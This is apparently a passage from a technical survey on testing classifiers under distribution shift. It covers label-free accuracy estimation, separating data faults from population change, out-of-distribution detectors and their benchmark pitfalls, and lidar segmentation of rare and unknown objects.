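No method has been clearly best in recent comparisons. *ALSA* (2025) introduces two estimators based on a network's raw scores. On CIFAR-10.2, one of them had an average error of 0.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the confidence threshold. On artificially corrupted images, the threshold was better, with an error of 2.3 points, compared with 5.1 and 4.2 for the new estimators.

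*ODD* (2025) uses disagreement between models to calculate a lower bound on accuracy. Its bound was closer to the true accuracy than the bound from an earlier method, Dis², but held slightly less often. A tester who needs a safe lower limit might therefore prefer Dis². *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying only on the model under test, whose predictions may be biased by the shift. It adds evidence from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

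Networks trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one. Most methods apply the same correction to both. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a tool called MOVAL in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*.

A hypothetical model predicts "healthy" 900 times, with 98% confidence and 96% accuracy, and "diseased" 100 times, with 62% confidence and 80% accuracy. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 94.4%, so its confidence seems to need no correction. If half of its predictions at a new hospital are "diseased", and each type of prediction has the same confidence and accuracy as before, its average confidence is 80% but its accuracy is 88%.

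MOVAL corrects each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. It can also estimate recall, precision, F1 and AUROC. Li and colleagues tested it on six tasks in 6,572 settings, mainly with changes in how images were acquired. They report estimation errors 43% lower than the best existing methods on real-world classification, and over 50% lower on segmentation, which labels each part of an image.

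If the true accuracy is 85%, a random sample of 100 labelled new cases estimates it with an average error of about 2.9 points, whatever the type of shift. With 400 cases, the error is about 1.4 points. The methods without labels match this on mild shifts but are much worse on difficult ones, so a hospital that can label 100 images before release should do so. Estimates without labels are more useful after release, when someone has to monitor the model every week but correct labels arrive months later. Before relying on such a method, the tester should try it on an earlier shift for which labels exist and measure its error.

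### Changed patients or broken data?

So far we have assumed that the recorded data are correct, but a database may fail to update, or an engineer may change how it calculates a value. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates such faults from real changes in the population.

The main example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. If customers start listening less, more of them will probably leave. If the software instead fails to match customers to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, the model receives similar data, but customers are no more likely to leave.

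Existing methods usually handle only one of these situations. Importance weighting gives old customers with low activity more weight to match the new data, which works if customers really have become less active. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and copies the old labels to the new records, which works if only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table shows the average error of each method's estimate of F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

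| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The software lost listening records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, both methods did worse than making no adjustment at all. Leest and colleagues instead recreate both changes on old data that already have labels:

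1. Use the system's logs to find out what went wrong, such as how many customers lost their records.
2. Introduce the same fault into the old data.
3. Reweight the old customers to resemble the new ones, using only information that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.
5. Repeat the test without one of the faults. The difference is the estimated benefit of repairing it.

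They tried this on twelve public datasets and three further tasks: predicting customer departures, taxi journey times and loan defaults. When some data were missing in the customer task, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points if they recreated both the population change and the fault. It was 4.5 points if they recreated only the population change, 12.3 if they recreated only the fault and 13.5 if they assumed that nothing had changed. The combined method was usually the best, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming an unchanged F1 was slightly more accurate.

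The last step can prevent wasted repairs. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, a failure to load customer profiles affected many people in week 6, but fixing it would barely have improved the model. Correcting the payment data would have helped most. In week 12, updating an old copy of the listening data would have lowered F1. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

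Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults, and in the main experiments they assumed that engineers had identified them correctly. Errors grew when some faults went unnoticed, although recreating the known ones still helped. The method also needs detailed logs and has so far been tested only on tabular data.

The same idea could help explain the X-ray model's 22% flag rate. If the rise began on the day a software update started compressing the images, the tester can compress the old labelled images the same way and run the model on them. A false-alarm rate of about 14% would suggest that the update caused the rise, in which case the hospital should fix the software. If the rate stays near 5%, a real increase in disease becomes more likely.

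## Inputs that belong to no known class: detectors and their limits

Tests for distribution shift compare batches of images, so they can't pick out one knee X-ray misfiled among a thousand chest X-rays. For that, a hospital needs an OOD detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar each input is and holds back those that score above a threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors since 2016, and scores on standard tests have improved. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution.

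### Why an unknown object gets a confident label

The softmax function converts a network's logits z into probabilities:

p(k|x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities a network assigns to the known classes always add up to 100%, so it must split that total between "diseased" and "healthy" for the knee, and between "dog" and "cat" for Tamang and colleagues' fox.

Ordinary training does not teach a network to signal doubt by splitting its probability evenly across the known classes when an input belongs to none of them. The network learns only the features that separate those classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled them as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. The dogs happened to fall on the truck side of the features it had learned, and its training had not required features that separate dogs from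 vehicles.

Confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Moving outwards in a fixed direction eventually leads into a region that never ends, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to distance. If the gap between two classes' logits is 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 73% at two units and 99.3% at ten. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It is more relevant to tables, where someone may enter a laboratory value in the wrong units.

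### Scores from an ordinary trained network

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC and FPR@95. To calculate FPR@95, they set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. A lower FPR@95 is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, maxₖ p(k|x), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The detector rejects inputs with low scores. This can work even when the network is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as long as it is more confident on familiar ones. One digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was 0.90. The method worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs were more like the training data.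 For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but 0.61 for words from blogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 4 give a confidence of 99.8%, and so do logits of 3 and −3. The energy score keeps the information about their size:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energies in these two cases are −10 and −3, and the detector rejects high values. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A familiar picture and a photograph of a house number had almost the same confidence, 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.2 and −7.1. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing confidence with energy reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33% but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to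 0.919, which is a good reason to report both measures.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class. This tends to happen but isn't guaranteed, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its probabilities.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the list of numbers f(x) that it calculates just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features μₖ of each class and a covariance matrix S that all the classes share. An input's score is its squared distance to the nearest class:

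d(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

The matrix S⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much familiar data vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 in the first adds 25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 0.25. The formula assumes the features of each class follow a normal distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that normal distributions with a shared covariance give probabilities of the softmax form.

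With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this distance detected 55% of house-number images, compared with 32% for maximum softmax probability. Adding a small calculated change to each image and combining scores from several layers of the network raised the figure to 96%. However, house numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and results have been much weaker on unknown images that more closely resemble the training data.

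### Outlier exposure, ensembles and density models

Outlier exposure retrains the network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the loss:

E[−ln p(y|x)] + λ E[−(1/K) Σₖ ln p(k|x′)]

The first average is over labelled training examples x and the second is over outliers x′. K is the number of classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability for each outlier. With two classes, an outlier given probabilities of 99% and 1% contributes 2.31 before weighting, and one given 50% for each class contributes 0.69.

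Hendrycks and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. By that measure, outlier exposure reduced false alarms from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The benefit sometimes carried over to very different inputs. For example, a model that reads house numbers, trained with natural photographs as outliers, could also flag emojis. Artificially noisy images didn't work as outliers because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern.

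The choice of outliers still matters. *AOE* (2026) reports that outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 achieved an AUROC of 0.999 when the unknowns came from Tiny ImageNet but only 0.767 when they came from CIFAR-10. The standard recipe takes its outliers from TIN-597, a collection related to Tiny ImageNet, which probably explains much of the difference.

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. Its advantage is that it can separate two kinds of doubt, using entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is highest when the probabilities are equal:

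H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

If two networks both give an X-ray a 50% chance of disease, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 and their disagreement is zero. The image is ambiguous, but the networks make the same prediction. If one gives it a 99% chance and the other 1%, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the disagreement is 0.64. The hope is that networks agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere.

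A density model learns p(x), how probable each input is, without using class labels. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that rejecting improbable inputs, seemingly the most direct solution, can fail badly. They trained density models on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. With one model, encoding a CIFAR-10 test image took an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value, but a house number took only 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high for the house number.

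In high-dimensional spaces, a point with high density need not resemble a typical sample. If we draw 3,072 numbers from a standard normal distribution and treat them as the coordinates of a point, that point almost always lies about √3,072, or 55, from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but almost no points fall near it.

Li and colleagues object more generally that the probability of an input being unfamiliar depends on p(x|OOD)/p(x), and a model of familiar data gives only the denominator. In their example, familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values rejects values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Rejecting only high values gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar values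 lie.

### How to test a detector

A tester can evaluate a detector in six steps:

1. List the foreign inputs that could really arrive. For the X-ray model, these include knees, blank exposures and lung diseases that were absent from training.
2. Include near unknowns as well as far ones. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, defines near unknowns as differing from the training data only in what they show, while far ones also differ obviously in style. A new lung disease is near. A holiday photograph is far, and catching it proves little.
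3. Make sure that the unknowns really are unknown. Remove images that also contain a known class, and check which classes the developer used to train the network and fit the detector.
4. Set the threshold on held-out familiar images alone, for example at the confidence that 5% of them fall below. Tuning it on the test's unknowns would make the detector look better than it is.
5. Report AUROC and FPR@95 for each type of unknown separately, with the number of cases. With 100 knees, an FPR@95 of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.
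6. Convert the results into the number of catches and false alarms expected in use.

Mistakes at the third step can reverse a result. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unknown class, and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector had included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC was 0.911.

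The same paper offers a way to test for this leak without retraining the network. If a simple classifier trained with the labels can separate the supposed unknowns from familiar data almost perfectly, but every detector fitted only to the familiar data does badly, the class has probably leaked. The test found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Among 24 pairs of standard datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns, which Balachandran considers a hard pair rather than a leak. Other faults are more common, and Balachandran cites earlier work showing that more than half the images in some popular sets of unknowns contained objects from the known classes.

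A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. If all the knee images come from another hospital, it may react to that hospital's machine, and then miss a knee imaged on the home hospital's machine. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated gain to such a clue. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unknowns from ImageNet's own validation set, which should make such clues rarer.

### What an FPR@95 of 60% costs in use

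Suppose 100 out of 100,000 images belong to no known class. A detector with an FPR@95 of 60% accepts 60 of them and flags the other 40. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 images from known classes, which causes about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct because images from unknown classes are so rare, as also happens when screening for a rare disease.

| FPR@95 | Foreign images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
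|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

If someone spends a minute on each alarm, checking the first detector's alarms takes 84 hours and finds 40 foreign images. Even a detector that catches every foreign image raises as many false alarms, because the 95% threshold fixes their number. That threshold is a convention for comparing detectors, and few hospitals would want to use it. A threshold that accepts 99.9% of familiar images would cause only about 100 false alarms, but FPR@95 doesn't show how many foreign images the detector would then catch. The tester has to measure that at the threshold the hospital will use.

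The threshold may also stop working as intended. If a new scanner lowers the network's confidence so that 20% of the scanner's images fall below the old threshold, the detector will reject those images even when the network's diagnoses are right.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues divide the common detectors into two groups. Feature-based detectors, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Logit-based detectors, such as maximum softmax probability and energy, measure how uncertain the network's prediction is among the known classes. Both kinds can miss the same input from an unknown class, and either can wrongly flag an input from a known class.

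A detector that relies on a network's features can fail when those features don't distinguish a new class from a known one. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

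Li and colleagues then examined larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with this advantage, the classifier made mistakes on the harder unfamiliar images, and they call its remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better.

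The Mahalanobis distance also gives weight to many features that don't help detection. When the researchers used the unknowns to select the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, so a developer could not have selected them in advance.

They tested logit-based detectors on 14 networks, using three sets of unknowns: textures, photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the averages for energy, entropy and the largest logit were also over 60%. On photographs of striped surfaces, the detectors performed close to chance.

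Detectors can also make the opposite error and reject a familiar image because it is ambiguous. Li and colleagues used labels collected by Beyer and colleagues to select ImageNet images with several valid labels. The networks correctly assigned low confidence to these images, but the detection scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Such a detector would often reject an ordinary photograph of a desk because it shows both a keyboard and a monitor.

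Their example from language is less convincing. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR@95 of 95% to 96%, no better than guessing, on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI poses the same task with the same possible answers, so accepting its sentences may be the right decision. On QNLI, a dataset based on questions about Wikipedia, they report 83% to 88% in their table but over 92% in their text.

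Li and colleagues also examine the main attempts to improve detectors. Combining features with logits helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about which model is right. This uncertainty shrinks with more data from known classes, even though inputs from unknown classes can still appear. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. The experiment varied only the last layer of one network, so it is weaker evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, which can differ in all their features.

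Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unknown objects, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by over ten points on familiar objects in a changed form, such as blurred images or pictures from another collection. A network trained to be unsure about unusual inputs may also become unsure about familiar objects that look unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a negligible effect on accuracy, but they measured it on unshifted data and chose λ to keep the effect small. They also added the outliers only during a short final stage of training, whereas Li and colleagues used them throughout and found that accuracy on unshifted data fell too. The drop in accuracy may therefore depend on how the outliers are used in training, and a developer who uses outlier exposure should measure accuracy on shifted data before and after.

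Another option is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more closely.

### What the benchmarks show

Detectors have improved on standard tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, and newer papers use the same framework. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes the usual sets of unknown inputs, with SSB-hard and NINCO near the known classes and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O far from them. The table gives FPR@95 for one network, as reported in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

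| Unknown images | Maximum softmax probability | Vendi novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 80.9% | 70.0% |
| NINCO (near) | 61.2% | 41.9% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 37.3% | 15.2% |
| Textures (far) | 60.9% | 42.9% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Average | 57.9% | 39.2% |

The new score is better on every set, and on average it catches 61% of the unknowns instead of 42%. It still accepts seven in ten images from SSB-hard. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* reports an even wider range for a method called ViM, which accepted 3% of the iNaturalist images but 73% of those from SSB-hard. An average over such different sets depends mostly on which sets it includes.

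A detector that works well on one network may also do poorly on another. In the Vendi comparison, an established method called ASH had an average FPR@95 of 94.8%, about the same as guessing. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) note in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that no single method does best on all of OpenOOD's measures. They also found that advanced detectors helped substantially with far unknowns but only marginally with near ones.

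Bigger pretrained networks give a larger gain. The next table, from Li, Lu and colleagues, shows FPR@95 when the detector uses the largest logit. The first network, DINOv2, is the predecessor of Meta's DINOv3, and the second comes from CLIP, which links images to text.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| CLIP (large) | 68.5% | 44.1% |
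| DINOv2 (largest) | 44.8% | 34.4% |

Li, Lu and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally helps, because a network that has learned more features is more likely to have one that distinguishes unknown inputs. DINOv2 detects over half of the ImageNet-OOD images, while ResNet-50 detects a fifth. But even with DINOv2's features, the linear classifier trained on unknown inputs had an error of over 5%, and real detectors did considerably worse.

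Some gains from pretraining may arise because the test classes were in the pretraining data. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K showed a sudden improvement on the test. That improvement is useful if the unknown-class inputs a detector receives after release also resemble the pretraining data, but it does not show how the detector will handle an object absent from that data.

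Balachandran's results also support the main criticism. Across 19 settings without leaks, a classifier trained on examples of the unknown inputs could separate them from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. Balachandran describes the two papers as complementary, since better test design can remove leaks.

### When detection is possible in theory

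A detector trained only on familiar data needs an assumption about where unknown inputs lie. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which assumptions are enough to make detection learnable. They distinguish uniform learning, where one can say in advance how many familiar examples are enough to reach a given error, from non-uniform learning, where the number needed is finite but varies from case to case with no fixed upper limit.

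| Assumption about familiar and foreign inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them is smooth | Possible | Possible with the same limit on size |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no holes or dents) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
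| As above, and the familiar inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible, even with a limit on size |

A simple detector explains the second row. It accepts any input within a distance τ of a training example and rejects the rest. If every foreign input is more than τ from every familiar one, the detector never accepts a foreign input. As examples accumulate, the accepted area covers nearly all the familiar inputs. If the familiar region has a limited size, a limited number of examples can cover it.

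That number may be impractically large. If each side is divided into tenths, covering a square takes 100 cells, a cube takes 1,000, and a 20-dimensional cube takes 10²⁰. Practical detectors therefore measure distance between a network's features instead of between raw pixels, which works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones. This can fail, as it did for the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats.

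Garov and Chaudhuri see their results as correcting earlier, more pessimistic theory. They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, but they do not identify those properties. Their theorems are compatible with the criticism by Li, Lu and colleagues, because detection can work when unknown inputs are far enough from familiar data in the right features, but familiar data alone cannot confirm that they will be.

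### Predicting errors instead of novelty

Some researchers would change the goal. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, so an ideal monitor rejects every input outside that scope and no others. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) adopts a similar goal and finds that OOD detectors are poorly suited to it. The two goals lead to different decisions:

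| Input | Ideal novelty detector | Ideal error monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chest X-ray, correct diagnosis | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary chest X-ray, wrong diagnosis | Accept | Reject |
| Chest X-ray from a new scanner, correct diagnosis | Reject | Accept |
| Knee | Reject | Reject |

The error monitor is usually closer to what a hospital needs. The original X-ray model was wrong about 5.5% of patients. At that rate, it would get about 5,500 of the 99,900 familiar images wrong, while only 100 images are foreign. Many of the novelty detector's 5,000 false alarms might also be cases the model got wrong, so it would be useful for a radiologist to review them.

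Benchmarks have moved partway towards this goal. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes a "full-spectrum" test in which the detector should accept familiar objects even when their style or image quality has changed. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* uses two scores, one for novelty and one for the chance of an error, and accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, one training method was better at detecting unfamiliar digits but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar images, so either test alone could mislead a developer choosing between methods.

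Its main measure, DS-F1, is the best F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves on a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs. Two scores can never do worse than one by this measure, because the search can ignore either score. But a developer must fix both thresholds before seeing the foreign inputs that occur in use, so performance may be lower there.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for a system that helps aircraft land. The monitor checks whether an image activates the internal features on which the system normally bases its predictions, and discards the prediction if they are missing. This could catch an image that looks normal and produces a confident prediction without activating those features. It would not catch the images of dogs that activated a network's features for trucks.

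Error prediction also leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. Any diagnosis the model gives for a knee is an error, so an error monitor must reject knees too, with no more information about unknown classes than a novelty detector has. Unlike a novelty detector, it can accept unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies correctly, but it must also catch the model's mistakes on familiar ones.

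If a hospital can name a type of foreign input in advance, it is better to collect examples and train a separate classifier to recognise them. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class works when its training examples resemble what will arrive, and misfiled knee images probably look much like one another. Checking the body part before diagnosis would also leave the disease model's training unchanged. The general detector then has to catch only the foreign inputs that nobody listed. The tester can estimate how well it does this by repeating its development, each time leaving out one known type of foreign input and testing the detector on it.

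## Driving scenes: when rare, ambiguous and unknown objects occur together

A self-driving car can face several of these problems on one street. For example, it may encounter a half-hidden cyclist, rarely seen in its training scans, beside a fallen ladder of a kind those scans never included. In *Understanding the Challenges When 3D Semantic Segmentation Faces Class Imbalanced and OOD*, Pan, Xie and Zhao (2022) tested these problems together on street scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses.

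A lidar scan is a cloud of points, and the network assigns each one a class. Pan and colleagues trained three networks on SemanticKITTI, a public collection of scans recorded from a car. PointNet++ was an early design, while RandLA-Net and Cylinder3D were among the best available at the time. The team merged similar labels, leaving 11 classes. Road had 730 million training points and riders had 390,000, a ratio of about 1,900 to one. The sensor makes the imbalance worse because it records far more points on nearby surfaces, which are mostly road and roadside plants. To compensate, the team gave a rider point 25 times the weight of a road point in training.

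### Why a large class can be harder than a small one

The table shows recall on test scans, and the last column shows where Cylinder3D applied the label "plants".

| Correct class | Training points (millions) | PointNet++ recall | RandLA-Net recall | Cylinder3D recall | Labelled plants by Cylinder3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 730 | 91% | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Plants | 522 | 87% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
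| Building | 268 | 75% | 94% | 95% | 3% |
| Fence | 143 | 29% | 76% | 82% | 8% |
| Car | 98 | 40% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Trunk | 12.4 | 7% | 68% | 73% | 21% |
| Pole | 5.8 | 37% | 72% | 76% | 9% |
| Sign | 1.2 | 11% | 44% | 56% | 10% |
| Bike | 1.1 | 0% | 64% | 53% | 35% |
| People | 0.57 | 0% | 84% | 71% | 15% |
| Rider | 0.39 | 8% | 87% | 82% | 3% |

RandLA-Net found 87% of rider points but only 76% of fence points, although fences had 370 times as many training points. Cylinder3D did as well on fences as on riders, and better on fences than on the person class, so rarer classes do not always get better results. Still, neither network did clearly better on fences than on riders, despite the extra training data.

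Pan and colleagues suggest that people, riders and cars are easier to learn because they have regular sizes and shapes. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since the classes also differ in many other ways. Training on smaller and smaller samples of fence points would show more directly how much the amount of data matters.

They also describe two properties that make a class hard. One is intraclass diversity, which means that members of the same class look very different. For example, plants include tree crowns and roadside shrubs, which formed two separate clusters when the team plotted Cylinder3D's features. Points from poorly learned classes often end up among the plants.

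The other property is interclass ambiguity. Trunks and poles are both thin upright columns, and a trunk whose crown is out of view can look like a pole. The feature plot placed trunks close to poles and people close to riders, but such plots compress many features into two dimensions, so closeness in them may not match the model's errors. Cylinder3D labelled only 1% of trunk points as poles but 21% as plants, and it labelled 26% of sign points as poles. Crowns grow on trunks and signs hang on poles, so some of these errors may come from uncertainty about where one part ends and the next begins.

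A scan taken a few metres further on may reveal the hidden crown, but it won't show where a trunk ends. Developers need a clearer labelling rule for that, and Pan and colleagues regard well-defined classes as the fundamental solution.

### Weighted precision

Plants are an easy class by the usual measures. Cylinder3D has a recall of 95% for them, and its ordinary precision, calculated from the confusion matrix and the class sizes, is also above 95%. The test set contains 146 million plant points but only 0.6 million bike points, so labelling a third of the bike points as plants hardly affects the precision for plants.

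Let p(r, c) be the share of points from class r that the network labels as class c, and let Nᵣ be the number of points in class r. Ordinary precision is:

precision(c) = N_c p(c, c) / Σᵣ Nᵣ p(r, c)

Pan and colleagues give every class the same influence by dropping the class sizes:

weighted precision(c) = p(c, c) / Σᵣ p(r, c)

The last column of the table adds up to 200%, so Cylinder3D's weighted precision for plants is 95/200, or 48%. RandLA-Net's is 47%. If a scan contained equal numbers of points from every class, more than half of the points that either model labelled as plants would be something else.

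No real street has that mix, so weighted precision doesn't predict how often a "plants" label will be wrong in use. It also changes if developers split or merge classes. It is useful for showing which labels the model wrongly gives to objects from rare classes. This matters because software that labels a pedestrian as a shrub may also predict that the pedestrian will stay still. Testers should report weighted precision alongside ordinary precision and list the classes responsible for a low value.

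### People and riders as unknown objects

In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues retrained the networks on scans without people or riders, then added both to the test scans. They took the figures from SemanticPOSS, a dataset with many more people and riders. They placed each figure on an empty stretch of road, calculated which laser beams it would block, and moved those beams' points onto its surface.

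Cylinder3D labelled 49% of the points on people and 58% of the points on riders as plants. It also labelled 70% of the points on bikes as plants, even though bikes were one of its training classes. The network therefore seems to have used "plant" as a default label for small, irregular objects, whether or not it had been trained on them.

The network's confidence did not reliably reveal these mistakes. Accepting a "plants" label only when confidence is above 90% rejects about 15% of correctly labelled plant points, but still accepts 30% of all rider points and 17% of all people points as plants.

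The team tried five scores, including maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of score. The scores worked well for points labelled road, whose features were far from those of people and riders, but badly for points labelled bike, plants, fence or building, whose features overlapped with those of the unknown objects. Li, Lu and colleagues later found the same weakness in image detectors.

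The experiment used networks that are now old, and it treated people and riders as unknowns, although any real driving system would train on them. The team chose these two classes because a second dataset could supply them, so the results may not apply to fallen cargo. The inserted people and riders came from a 40-beam scanner, but the scans they were added to came from a 64-beam one. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *DriveOSS* that inserted objects cannot fully reproduce real reflections, noise and occlusion.

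### Real objects on the road

In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) used real objects instead. They placed items such as chairs and a computer monitor on quiet roads and drove past them with a 128-beam scanner while spotters watched for traffic. They staged 68 sequences this way and recorded two more of objects they came across on public roads. They chose objects that did not occur in the training data, even unlabelled, and kept 51 sequences as a hidden test set.

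A typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to the unexpected object. The benchmark therefore reports average precision, a form of AUPRC. It also reports FPR@95, which here means the share of ordinary points that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.

The table shows results on the hidden test set. An object counts as found only if its predicted and true points have an IoU of at least 0.5. The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1 for objects.

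| Detector | FPR@95 | Average precision | Objects found | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 81.5% | 1.0% | 26% | About 2,300 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 58.1% | 5.2% | 17% | About 200 |
| LIDO (2026) | 34.3% | 15.0% | – | – |
| NDP (2026) | 3.3% | 61.3% | 26% | About 40 |

The first two rows are baselines from Nekrasov and colleagues, who found that networks often mislabelled unexpected objects with high confidence. One network labelled a chair in the road as a vehicle.

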